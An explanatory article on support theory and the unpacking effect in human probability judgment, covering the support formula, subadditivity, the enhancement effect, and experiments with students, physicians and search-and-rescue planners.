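# Support theory and the unpacking effect: why judged parts add up to more than the judged whole

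## Probabilities of a whole and of its parts

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994), is a psychological account of how people judge the probability of events. The theory holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The best-known example is the unpacking effect, in which the judged probability of an event tends to rise when its description lists ways it could happen. People also often give the separate parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole.

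Causes of death make a convenient example. Suppose a researcher asks some people how probable it is that a randomly chosen person who died last year died of natural causes, and asks a second, similar group how probable it is that the person died of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause. Say the first group answers 60% on average and the second 70%. The figures are invented, but the direction is the one that Tversky and Koehler describe. What is odd is that both groups have answered the same question. Heart disease and cancer are natural causes, and "some other natural cause" takes in all the rest, so no death falls under one wording and outside the other. Nor does the longer wording bring any news, since everyone knows that people die of heart disease and cancer. (The choice of causes does matter. A list of rare ones can push the answer down, as Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski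 (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, report for "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".)

"Natural causes" is a packed description because it names an event without listing its components. "Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" is an unpacked description of the same event. Its last item is called the catch-all and covers whatever the list leaves out. Support theorists also call the packed description an "implicit disjunction" and the unpacked one an "explicit disjunction", where a disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or". Some lists need no catch-all because their components already cover the whole event. For example, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, unpack "homicide" into "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger".

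### The rules

In probability theory, an event has the same probability however it is described. Psychologists call this description invariance, or extensionality, after "extension", the logician's term for the set of cases a description covers. A throw of two dice has 36 equally likely outcomes, and "a total of ten" covers three of them: four and six, five and five, and six and four. "A double five, or a six and a four" covers the same three, so both descriptions have a probability of 3/36, or about 8%. Someone who judges one to be 8% likely and the other 12% has made a mistake.

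The rule applies only if the person answering takes the two descriptions to cover the same cases. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, discuss a question about whether an Italian businessman will travel next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Someone might reasonably take this to be a question about Eastern Europe. A low answer would then not be an error, because it would answer a narrower question. As a precaution, they also state the alternative, adding "as opposed to not travelling to any European city". This makes the narrow reading harder to sustain but cannot rule it out.

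When the parts of an event exclude one another and together make up the whole, their probabilities add up to the probability of the whole. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, illustrate this with the man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. A judge (the usual term in this literature for anyone who states a probability) who gives 30% to "bachelor" and 15% to "divorced or widowed" must therefore give 45% to "unmarried". Tversky and Kahneman point out that additivity holds even for one-off events like this one, and that it does not require the elementary cases to be equally likely.

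If the parts exclude one another and cover every possibility, they form a partition, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Koehler and colleagues give the example of a student who is certain to major in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. A judge may give these 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, or any other four numbers with the same total. Giving each major 40% makes 160%, which no state of knowledge could justify. If there are only two parts, the probability of one determines the other, so 35% for economics means 65% for some other major.

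Under a weaker rule, monotonicity, a part cannot be more probable than the whole that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman call this the extension rule. If "unmarried" gets 45%, "bachelor" can get at most 45%. For statements joined by "or", a judge must hold "A or B" at least as likely as A and at least as likely as B, as Carlson and Yates (1989) state in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*. For statements joined by "and", "A and B" can be no more likely than either one alone. Monotonicity holds whether or not the parts overlap or depend on each other. But it is easy to satisfy. A judge who gives 45% to "unmarried", 40% to "bachelor" and 40% to "divorced or widowed" satisfies monotonicity but breaks the addition rule by 35 points.

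Overlapping parts do not add. Let the chance of rain be 40% on Saturday and 30% on Sunday, with a 20% chance that it rains on both days. The chance of rain at some point in the weekend is then 50% and not 70%, because the sum counts the wet-on-both-days case twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For overlapping parts, the sum is therefore only an upper bound on the whole, and the largest single part is a lower bound. A judge who doesn't know how rain on one day is related to rain on the other could put the chance of a wet weekend anywhere from 40% to 70% without contradiction. A sum above the whole is not an error here, but a judgment of 75% for the weekend would be, because there is no third day to account for the extra probability. The gap between the sum and the whole grows with the number of parts. If three independent events each have a 20% chance, their probabilities sum to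 60%, while the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The probabilities of different causes of death add up only because the question assigns each death to a single cause. If the researcher asked what share of the dead *had* heart disease and what share *had* cancer, many people would belong to both groups, and the two answers could correctly sum to more than the share who had at least one of the diseases. A researcher therefore has to establish whether the categories overlap before concluding that a set of probabilities is too large.

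A list of routes gives several ways an outcome could happen, any one of which would be enough. When the routes exclude one another, their probabilities can be added to get a total, a method niplav (2024) calls additive decomposition. A chain of stages multiplies the conditional probabilities of steps that must all happen. In niplav's example of fetching bread from a bakery, four steps at 75%, 99%, 70% and 90% give about 47%. The worry that long chains produce falsely low figures is known by Eliezer Yudkowsky's term, the multiple-stage fallacy.

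### Two measurements

Researchers test these rules in two ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

One group judges the packed description of an event and another judges the unpacked one. Each person gives a single number for the whole event. This tests description invariance. A higher number for the unpacked description is the unpacking effect.

(b) People judge the probability of each component separately. The researcher then adds up these probabilities and compares the sum with the judged probability of the whole, to test whether the judgments follow the addition rule.

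If the components form a partition of everything that could happen, the whole is certain, so measurement (b) does not need a judgment of it and the researcher can compare the sum with 100%. The question about the student's major, for example, sets each major in turn against "some other major", and the four answers should total 100%.

In psychology, subadditivity means that the judged whole is less than the sum of its separately judged parts, and superadditivity means that it is more. The prefixes describe the whole, which can confuse a reader who has seen the finding described as "the parts are too big". Mathematicians, however, call ordinary probability subadditive because the probability of a union is always less than or equal to the sum of the probabilities, which is the upper bound in the rainy weekend example. Psychologists apply the term to mutually exclusive parts, where the whole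 and the sum should be equal and a gap in either direction is an error.

The standard theory of probability requires additivity, but some theorists have proposed rules of belief that do not. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, a detective with strong evidence that one of two brothers committed a crime, and nothing to tell them apart, may put full belief in "one of the brothers" and none in either brother singly. This pattern is superadditive, since the whole gets more belief than its parts combined. Shafer's theory does not allow the subadditive pattern, in which the parts add up to more than the whole, and Koehler and colleagues cite sums above 100% as evidence against the theory as a description of how people judge.

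Measurements (a) and (b) can give different results. In an invented example, the judged probability of a death by homicide is 20% for the packed description and 23% for "by an acquaintance or by a stranger". In separate questions, it is 16% for an acquaintance and 17% for a stranger. The gap is 3 points under (a) and 13 under (b), because the separate judgments sum to 33%. Koehler and colleagues build two steps into the theory as assumptions about support, the strength of evidence that the theory converts into a probability. They assume that a packed description generally has no more support than an unpacked one, and that the unpacked one has no more than the combined support of its components when the judge weighs each alone. Measurement (b) covers both steps, while (a) covers only the first.

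The two differences can even have opposite signs. Suppose people give 60% to "natural causes" and 50% to "asthma, the flu or some other natural cause", but give 5%, 5% and 60% when asked about the three items separately. Listing the items lowers the judgment by 10 points, yet the separate judgments add up to 70%, which is 10 points more than the judgment for "natural causes".

The terminology has added to the confusion. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai use "implicit subadditivity" for the tendency to give an unpacked description a probability at least as high as the packed one. This is a result of type (a) and involves no addition. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), on travel decisions, conflates the two types in its abstract, where unpacking a description raises its judged probability, "yielding subadditivity". But a rise from 60% to 70% between two wordings does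 not show what probability the same people would give to heart disease on its own.

### Different people for different questions

Most studies put the packed and the unpacked question to different people, because someone who has just said 60% for "natural causes" will probably notice that the longer version is the same question and repeat the answer. Repeating it would show that the person can recognise the equivalence when they see both descriptions, but not how they judge when they see only one, as is usual outside the laboratory.

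Tversky and Kahneman draw this distinction for monotonicity. In an indirect test, one group judges the whole and another judges the part, and the researcher learns whether judgments conform to the rule. In a direct test, the same person sees both, and the researcher learns whether people use an opportunity to compare them. Kahneman and Tversky had raised the general problem a year earlier, in *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982). Among the complications of such research, they list the "demand characteristics" of experiments that put every question to the same person, which are the cues participants use to work out what the experimenter expects. They also mention "Socratic hints", questions that create an intuition while testing for it.

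As a compromise, Koehler and colleagues had each participant judge all four majors, but scattered the questions and gave the student a new first name each time "to avoid an explicit demand for additivity". The only evidence about each student was one course they had taken, so a consistent judge had no reason to distinguish between two students who had taken the same course.

A drawback of using separate groups is that no participant contradicts themselves. The inconsistency is between groups, and it counts against individuals only if random assignment made the groups alike. The choice of average also matters. Suppose three perfectly consistent people judge two exclusive parts and their whole. The first answers 10%, 40% and 50%, the second 40%, 10% and 50%, and the third 40%, 40% and 80%. The median is 40% for each part and 50% for the whole, so the medians of the parts sum to 80% and look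 badly subadditive. The means are 30%, 30% and 60%, which add exactly. A sum of medians is therefore weaker evidence than a sum of means for measurement (b). Measurement (a) does not have this problem because it compares two answers about one event instead of adding answers together.

### Which answer is wrong

If the packed description gets 60% and the separate parts sum to 75%, at least one of the answers is wrong. The parts may be too high, the whole may be too low, or both. If death records show that the true share is 90%, both totals are too low, and the sum of the parts is closer. A judge who gives 4% to one part, 6% to the other and 10% to the whole is consistent but may still be far from the true share.

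Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge may properly assign different probabilities to the same event. Outside random sampling, they write, probability theory does not determine the right probabilities but "merely imposes constraints on the relations among them". Someone can check judgments about causes of death against records, but there are no such records for an event that will happen once or not at all. In that case, a judge who discovers the inconsistency can fix it by raising the whole to 75%, lowering the parts until they sum to 60%, or choosing a total in between. All of these repairs satisfy the rules of probability, so a reason for choosing one has to come from evidence about the event or about how people arrive at such numbers.

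## How support theory turns a description into a probability

Tversky and Koehler's account of how people arrive at such numbers has three steps. The judge reads a description, say "natural causes", and evidence for it comes to mind. Taken together, that evidence has a certain strength, which is the support of the description, s(A). The judge forms an impression of the alternative hypothesis in the same way, and then reports the share of the total support that belongs to the focal hypothesis:

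P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here P(A, B) is the judged probability that A holds rather than B, given that exactly one of them does. If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, the judged probability of natural causes is 60%. Supports of 60 and 40 would give the same result, since only the ratio matters. Unlike probabilities, support has no upper limit, and the supports of rival hypotheses can all rise together.

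Koehler and colleagues allow support to come from data, such as the homicide rate in a population, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer. More important for the unpacking effect, the judge forms one overall impression of a description instead of adding up the support for each of its members. Tversky and Koehler assume "recognition of exclusivity, but not perfect recall" (quoted in Narens, 2003, *A theory of belief*). A judge knows that the biological sciences and the physical sciences do not overlap, but may be unable to list the disciplines in either. The impression then leaves out evidence for any discipline the judge does not think of.

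### What follows from the ratio

If the question is turned round, so that B becomes the focal hypothesis, the denominator stays the same and the two answers must add up to 1:

P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

The derivation works only if a description has the same support whether it is the hypothesis being judged or the alternative. This is usually true, but it can fail, for instance with very obscure general-knowledge questions.

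Judged probabilities add up to more than 100% when one side of the question groups several possibilities together. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) points out that the two answers typically do not exceed 100% when each side has a single possibility. This rules out the explanation that people simply favour whichever hypothesis the question asks about, because that would push the total above 100% in this case too.

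Researchers can also test the ratio without measuring support. The odds of A against B should equal s(A)/s(B). Suppose a fan compares teams two at a time, assuming one of the pair wins the title, and judges team A twice as likely as team B and team B three times as likely as team C. The support for B cancels out, so the fan should put the odds of A against C at six to one, or a probability of 86%. If the fan said 70% instead, no set of support values could reproduce all three judgments. The requirement that odds multiply in this way is called the product rule, and it is one of the theory's axioms.

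### What a list does to support

So far nothing in the theory produces an unpacking effect. That takes a further assumption about how the support of a packed description relates to the support of its components. Let A be a packed description and let A1 and A2 be exclusive components that together make it up. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler assumed that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) = s(A1) + s(A2)

The inequality on the left restates the earlier assumption that listing components cannot lower support. The equality on the right means that, once the components are listed, each gets as much support as it would if judged alone. Any loss of support therefore comes from packing the components into a single description. Here too, the judge has to recognise that the two descriptions cover the same cases.

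The equality has a testable consequence. Take some third possibility D, exclusive of both components. The support for "A1 or A2" is s(A1) + s(A2), so its judged probability against D is

P(A1 or A2, D) = (s(A1) + s(A2)) / (s(A1) + s(A2) + s(D))

The judge could next evaluate A1 against "A2 or D", and then A2 against "A1 or D". Both probabilities have the same denominator as before, and their numerators are s(A1) and s(A2), so they add up to the probability of "A1 or A2". Under the 1994 theory, the judged probability of a listed description should therefore equal the sum of the probabilities its parts get separately, provided the separate questions also list their alternatives.

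People turned out to give it less. In *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997), Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky reported cases in which "A1 or A2" received a lower probability than the two components received between them, and they replaced the equality with a second inequality:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

They proposed two reasons why the judged probability of a list might be lower than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. One is repacking. Brenner and Koehler illustrate unpacking with the description "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". A reader may notice that business and pleasure cover nearly every reason for flying to Miami, and go back to thinking about a flight to Miami without considering the two reasons separately. The other reason is anchoring. The reader estimates the probability of a business trip, then raises the figure to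 account for pleasure trips, but not by enough.

Repacking can at most reverse the unpacking, which returns support to s(A). Anchoring could take support below s(A) if the first component is weak and the judge adjusts only slightly from it. The left-hand inequality rules this out, but it is an assumption that doesn't follow from anchoring.

An experiment by Koehler and colleagues shows how badly the equality can fail. They gave 182 Stanford undergraduates a version of the question about a student's major. Most judged the probability of one major "rather than another social science". A group of 31 saw the other three majors by name, as in "economics rather than political science, psychology, or sociology". If a listed description had the full support of its components, the four probabilities in this second group would have to total 100%. They totalled between 127% and 159%, depending on the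 student and on how much the participants knew about him or her. Without the names, in the first group, the totals were higher, from 138% to 188%. Averaged over the six versions of the task, the total was about 163% without the list and 143% with it, so the list removed roughly a third of the excess over 100%.

The 1997 theory accommodates such results at the price of predicting less. Narens sets out the axioms of both versions. In 1994, Tversky and Koehler proved that a support scale exists if and only if a person's judgments satisfy four conditions: the two answers about a pair sum to 1, the product rule holds, the unpacking principle just derived holds, and so does a condition called proportionality. Proportionality requires that the odds of A over B stay the same when C joins the field, so that P(A, B or C) stands to P(B, A or C) as P(A, B) stands to P(B, A). The 1997 version keeps the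 condition on pairs and a slightly stronger product rule. It drops proportionality, which depended on additive lists, and weakens the unpacking principle to an inequality between odds:

R(A, B) ≤ R(A1 or A2, B) ≤ R(A1, B) + R(A2, B)

where R(A, B) is the odds of A over B. Any answer between the two limits is now acceptable. An answer for the list that falls below the answer for the packed description would still contradict the theory.

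### One example, four questions

Some invented support values illustrate how much wording matters. "Natural causes" has a support of 6 when packed and 9 when described as "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause". Each of these three components has a support of 4 when considered alone, for a total of 12. "Unnatural causes" has a support of 4 when packed and 6 when described as "an accident, a homicide or another unnatural cause".

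| Focal hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | Supports | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | Unnatural causes | 6 and 4 | 60% |
| Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause | Unnatural causes | 9 and 4 | 69% |
| Natural causes | An accident, a homicide or another unnatural cause | 6 and 6 | 50% |
| Each natural cause in turn | The other two natural causes or an unnatural cause | 4 and 12 | 25% each, 75% in total |

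The judge's knowledge is the same throughout, yet the judged chance of a natural death ranges from 50% to 75%. In the last row, the alternative is still a list. If it were instead packed into "some other cause", with a support of 8, each natural cause would get 4/12, or 33%. The probabilities of the natural causes would then add up to 100%, leaving nothing for accidents.

A list on both sides gives 9/(9 + 6), which is 60% again. The answer changes only when one side gets a fuller description than the other. Narens's reformulation makes this easier to see by separating support into two factors. The first is the probabilistic strength of the event, which is the same however anyone describes it, and the second is the distortion that the wording introduces. In the example, the strengths could be 12 for natural and 8 for unnatural causes, with a distortion factor of one half for packed descriptions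 and three quarters for listed ones. When the distortion factors on the two sides are equal, they cancel, and the judged probability is what the strengths alone would give. An even-handed question can therefore remove the effect of the wording even if the judge doesn't remember everything, though the strengths themselves may still be wrong.

### The experiments of 1994

Tversky and Koehler's question about causes of death produced the unpacking effect, shown in the second row of the table. *Support Theory* also reports that judged probability fell when they unpacked the alternative, as shown in the third row. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues applied the same idea to physicians in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had anticipated this idea in their work on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can break down.

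One objection is that a question can contain a hint. When a researcher asks about heart disease in particular, a participant may reasonably infer that the researcher knows it is common, and give a higher answer for that reason.

Tversky and Koehler answered this objection with a study that used telephone numbers. They asked each participant to take the last digit of his or her own number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Someone whose number ended in 8, for example, estimated the percentage with eight children. Participants had no reason to take the 8 as a hint that large families are common, because it came from their own telephone number. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though each couple can be counted under only one digit.

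That rules out the hint as a complete explanation of excessive sums. It is a weaker argument against the hint in the other measurement, where a single question lists several components, because the researcher chooses the list and a participant could still read something into the choice.

*Support Theory* also reports that the excess is larger when people judge the probability of a single case than when they judge a frequency. Koehler and colleagues later tested both wordings on 170 Stanford undergraduates. One group estimated the probability that a particular student who had taken a statistics course was majoring in economics, and did the same for three other majors. Another group estimated the proportion of social science majors in the statistics course who were majoring in each subject. The four probabilities totalled 187% and the four proportions 161%. For a French literature course, the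 totals were 157% and 111%. Judging proportions nearly removed the excess for French literature, but the total for statistics was still 61 points above 100%.

### Evidence that favours everyone

The difference between statistics and French literature is an instance of what Koehler, Brenner and Tversky call the enhancement effect, in which evidence that fits every hypothesis raises the total of the judged probabilities. The chapters of a mystery novel may make every suspect look more guilty, but only one did it, so the probabilities of guilt should still total 100%.

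In the experiment with scattered questions about students' majors, Koehler and colleagues had 115 participants and used four courses as evidence. A separate group of 46 students rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each course was related to each major. They rated statistics and Western civilization as closely related to the social sciences, and French literature and modern physics as remote from them. The total probability rose with the ratings, from 142% for physics and 161% for French literature to 196% for Western civilization and 218% for statistics.

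Totals above 100% follow from the support formula as soon as a packed alternative loses support. Totals that *vary* in this way do not. Let w be the fraction of their support that the other three majors keep when the question packs them together as "some other major":

P(A, not A) = s(A) / (s(A) + w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)))

If w is a constant, doubling all four supports doubles everything above and below the line, and the answer stays where it was. A course that made every major twice as plausible would leave the total unchanged. To get enhancement, w has to fall as the focal hypothesis gets stronger, and Koehler and colleagues propose the simplest rule that does this:

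w = 1 − β × s(A)

The idea is that someone with good reason to expect psychology will not consider which majors "not psychology" includes. If psychology seems unlikely, the judge is more likely to go through the other majors one by one.

They used the relatedness ratings as support values and estimated β at 0.107. For a student who took statistics, psychology has a rating of 7.33 and the other three majors total 21.71. Without discounting, psychology would get a probability of 25%. Under the rule, w is about 0.22, which reduces the other majors' support to 4.7 and raises psychology's probability to 61%. Participants gave it 59% on average. Across all 16 combinations of course and major, the predictions correlated with participants' average judgments at 0.94, compared with 0.62 for a model with a constant w.

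However, the straight line cannot be right over the whole scale. For economics, rated 8.73 with statistics, the same arithmetic gives 87%, but participants said 66%. A rating above about 9.3 would also make w negative, so support for the alternatives would count against them. The idea that stronger hypotheses face weaker opposition can still be right, but the formula looks like an approximation that works best in the middle of the range.

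Participants may have confused the question with its reverse, but this can't account for the whole effect. Asked how likely a statistics student is to major in psychology, they may have thought of how likely a psychology major is to take statistics, a probability that can be high for all four majors at once. Koehler and colleagues tested this by putting the reversed question to 35 students. Every reversed judgment was higher than the original for the two typical courses and lower for the two atypical ones. People who confused the questions would have given similar answers to both.

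Adding evidence can raise the total, just as exchanging it can. In one version of the task, a student called Greg had taken a philosophy course on logic, and the judged probabilities of the four majors totalled 148%. When participants also learned that he had studied comparative government, worked with disabled children, worked at an investment bank and cared about class differences, the total rose to as much as 188%. Each detail pointed to a different major, but it also made the whole description less probable for any given major, because fewer students fit a longer description. This is a second reason to doubt that people were judging the probability of the evidence.

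In a murder case adapted from a P. D. James novel, the probabilities participants assigned to four suspects rose from a total of 143% to 181% as the story supplied stronger motives and weaker alibis. Participants lowered their estimate for the artist, the only suspect who gained an alibi, so they were not simply raising every estimate. Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern in older crime-story data from Robinson and Hastie, where each participant judged every suspect. Those totals were roughly 150% with no incriminating clues, 250% with two and 430% with four. When a clue implicated one suspect, people raised that suspect's probability and tended to leave the others unchanged.

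### How much a component keeps

The fraction w treats the packed alternative as a block. Brenner and Koehler wanted to know what happens to each component inside it, so they gave every component its own weight. With five possibilities, the support of "not A" becomes

s(not A) = w(B)s(B) + w(C)s(C) + w(D)s(D) + w(E)s(E)

where each weight may also depend on which hypothesis is focal. A weight of 1 means that the component counts as fully inside the packed description as it would alone, and a weight of 0.5 means that half its support has disappeared.

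To estimate the weights, researchers asked 186 people at the University of Waterloo about the 1998 Oscar for Best Picture. A control group divided 100% among the five nominated films at once. Everyone else first judged a single film, rated it on several qualities, and then divided the remaining percentage among the other four. In the control group, *Titanic* got 56.0% and *As Good As It Gets* 12.3%, a ratio of 4.55. Among those who had first judged *As Good As It Gets*, the figures were 46.0% and 14.7%, a ratio of 3.13. Dividing 3.13 by 4.55 gives 0.69, so *Titanic* kept 69% of its support when it was grouped under "some other film".

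Starting with the favourite had a much stronger effect. People who judged *Titanic* first gave it 76.9%, and its four rivals kept on average only 38% of their support. People who judged *The Full Monty* first gave it 8.4%, little more than the 7.1% in the control group, and its rivals kept 83%. The five films judged first totalled 135%. (*Titanic* won, so the inflated figure was the better forecast, though a single award is not much to go on.)

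Brenner and Koehler repeated the exercise with other students and other awards, with basketball fans predicting a college championship, and with estimates of how many students take each major. Across the six data sets, 89% of the weights were below 1, as support theory predicts. In 80% of the comparisons, a component had a lower weight when the focal hypothesis was stronger, which is the enhancement effect at the level of single components. Brenner and Koehler also suspected that strong components lose proportionally more than weak ones, because a vague thought such as "gritty crime films don't win Oscars" helps all the rivals of *L.A. Confidential* about equally. The evidence for this was thin, since the pattern appeared in 60% of comparisons and chance would give 50%.

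They summarised the weights with a linear rule, in which the weight of B inside "not A" is

w(B, not A) = 1 − α × s(B) − β × s(A)

This model accounted for between 94% and 99.7% of the variation in the average judgments, but one that gave every component the same weight did about as well in three of the six data sets. The assumption of no discounting clearly fails, since it accounted for only 35% of the variation in the estimates of student numbers. The enhancement pattern also did not hold in that data set, appearing in 42% of comparisons. Components seem to lose support when a description packs them together, but it is much less certain exactly which ones lose most.

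One weakness of the method is that participants' percentages do not always add up as instructed. In the first Oscar experiment, Brenner and Koehler had to discard 54 further participants for this reason, nearly all from the groups that judged one film first. Many had made the other four films alone add up to 100%. In the basketball study, a computer program rejected such answers, and the totals were still around 130%.

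A weight also does not measure how much a person thought about a film. Someone may give *As Good As It Gets* 15% without thinking of *The Full Monty*, then give *The Full Monty* a sizable probability when asked for one. Brenner and Koehler compare their weights to a model of how a shopper values a television by size, price and picture quality. The model may predict the purchase even if the shopper just liked the set.

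### Forgetting and overlooking

Researchers usually give two possible reasons why packing reduces support. A list may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or it may make cases they already knew about more prominent. Brenner and Koehler mention both reasons without choosing between them, as do Koehler and colleagues.

Forgetting is a more plausible cause in some cases than in others. A layperson asked why a car won't start could easily forget half the possible faults, but people are unlikely to forget that some travelers fly to Miami for pleasure, or that a murderer may or may not know the victim. In most of the experiments described above, the possibilities were similarly hard to forget. The Oscar questionnaire printed the five nominees at the top, and the judges of Greg's major had just read that there were four to choose from, yet their totals were far above 100%. When the question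 named the other three majors again, the total dropped, although the judges already knew the names. So prominence must be able to produce the effect without forgetting. These experiments cannot show how much forgetting adds when there is something to forget.

Koehler and colleagues offer a more specific guess about how known cases come to count for less. They think people first merge the alternatives into a composite and then ask how well the evidence fits it. Suppose a burglar had a key to the shop, and the suspects are four employees, each of whom has a key. Someone who compares one suspect with "one of the other employees" will find the two descriptions equally well supported, although the second stands for three people. If they relied only on this comparison, they would give each suspect 50%, for a total of 200%. The composite is also unlikely to include details about individuals. If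 one of the other suspects is left-handed, a clue that the burglar was left-handed may therefore seem irrelevant.

Either cause would make a longer description at least as convincing as a short one. This prediction is the part of the theory most open to dispute. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the listed cases were and did not find the increase that support theory predicts. They suggest that people already read "natural causes" narrowly, as referring to its typical members, so listing those members would add little.

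Recent experiments address these questions only indirectly. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, replicated an experiment on partition dependence in a registered study with 603 American participants. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, examined lists that give a probability for each pathway to an outcome. Earlier researchers had found that people who see all these probabilities judge the outcome *less* likely, and had suggested that seeing several low figures prompts discouraging thoughts. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. They then tested in six preregistered experiments whether participants had misunderstood the figures.

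Of the 115 people whom Koehler and colleagues asked about the four courses, 108 gave probabilities that summed to more than 100%. The excess in the college-major totals therefore can't be explained by a few people misreading the question, although a few such people could cause a similar shift in an average, which is what most studies of unpacking report.

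## Physicians, bookmakers and other experts

Most participants in these experiments were students who judged subjects they had little training in and lost nothing by being wrong, so the effect might be limited to people who are guessing. Physicians estimate the chances of a diagnosis as part of their work, search planners assign probabilities to areas on a map, and bookmakers lose money if their odds are too generous. The probabilities of the parts add up to more than that of the whole in all three groups, although the bookmakers' figures have other explanations.

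### Medical training

Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. The patient was a 67-year-old retired farmer who had just had a heart attack, but had no fluid in his lungs, no low blood pressure and no confusion. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, assigned at random. The average judgments were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the averages should total 100%, but they total 164%. With only about 13 physicians per outcome, the total is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, 134% to 194%, is entirely above 100%.

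Forgetting can't explain this result, since the four outcomes only divide a single stretch of time. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute it to attention. They had told the physicians that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which made the physicians less likely to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was probable.

With only two outcomes, the excess disappeared. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. The comparison is imperfect because the judges changed as well as the number of outcomes.

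In another experiment, 59 house officers (physicians in hospital training) at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half of them divided a total probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others' list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. The three added diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list cover the same illnesses, but together they received 69%. Gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

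Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that spot, so the physicians with the short list almost certainly knew of it. But partition dependence could have produced some of the difference, because someone who gave every line an equal share would put 33% on the catch-all in the short list and 67% on the corresponding four lines of the long one.

Listing more possible diagnoses can also change medical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a CAT scan of the head for a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended the scan. When it mentioned sinusitis and four other conditions, including bleeding around the brain, 32% did. It is harder here to rule out that the list acted as a hint, because a student could reasonably wonder why the examiner had mentioned bleeding.

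All of these are differences between groups. At the individual level, Cahan and colleagues (2003), cited by Hill (2012) in *Cognition in the woods*, found that 65% of physicians who estimated the probabilities of possible causes of a hypothetical patient's chest pain were subadditive.

### Years of practice

Hill's participants were 32 men at a search and rescue conference. They had planned an average of about 26 searches each, ranging from one to 200, and all had training in using probabilities. In a real search, planners divide an area into segments, give each segment a probability, and reserve some probability for the "rest of the world", a catch-all for everywhere outside the area.

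Hill gave the planners a map and a fictional case. A 27-year-old deer hunter was missing in a Nova Scotia forest, and the search area was 29 square kilometres, bounded mostly by water. Every planner first judged the probability that the hunter was inside the search area and the probability that he was outside it. Half of them then judged the probability that he was in each of five segments of the area, and the other half judged the probability that he had left by each of five possible exits. Finally, all the planners judged the inside and outside probabilities again.

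The planners assigned the five segments a total of 107%, against 82% for the area as a whole. They assigned the five exits a total of 72%, against 19% for the outside as a whole. Each planner had judged the whole before the parts, and 25 of the 32 contradicted themselves by giving the parts a higher total.

Practice made no measurable difference. The excess averaged 42 points among planners who had planned 15 or more searches and 36 points among those who had planned ten or fewer. But each half had only 16 men, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The standard deviation for the exits was also large, at 58 points, so 72% poorly describes what a typical planner said.

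The second round of judgments changed much less. Planners who had gone through the exits raised the probability that the hunter was outside from 19% to 22%, while those who had gone through the segments lowered it from 16% to 14%. The two changes differed significantly, but only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect, eight of them from the more experienced half. The exits received a total of 72% when judged one at a time, but going through them raised the judgment of the whole by only about three points. Some planners may have stuck to their first answer to be consistent, so three points could be an underestimate.

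Even a small shift can matter once the search begins. Suppose crews cover the whole area without finding the hunter, and would have had a 70% chance of finding him if he was there. By Bayes' theorem,

P(outside, given not found) = P(outside) / (1 − 0.7 × P(inside))

A team that started at 14% should now be at 35%, and a team that started at 22% should be at 48%. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it. Hill suggests that planners go through the exits before the segments, or that half the team starts with the exits and half with the segments. But a team that overrates the chance that the person is outside may abandon the right area too early, because searchers often walk past a victim. Search software can scale down probabilities that add up to more than 100%, but that does not undo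 a shift between inside and outside.

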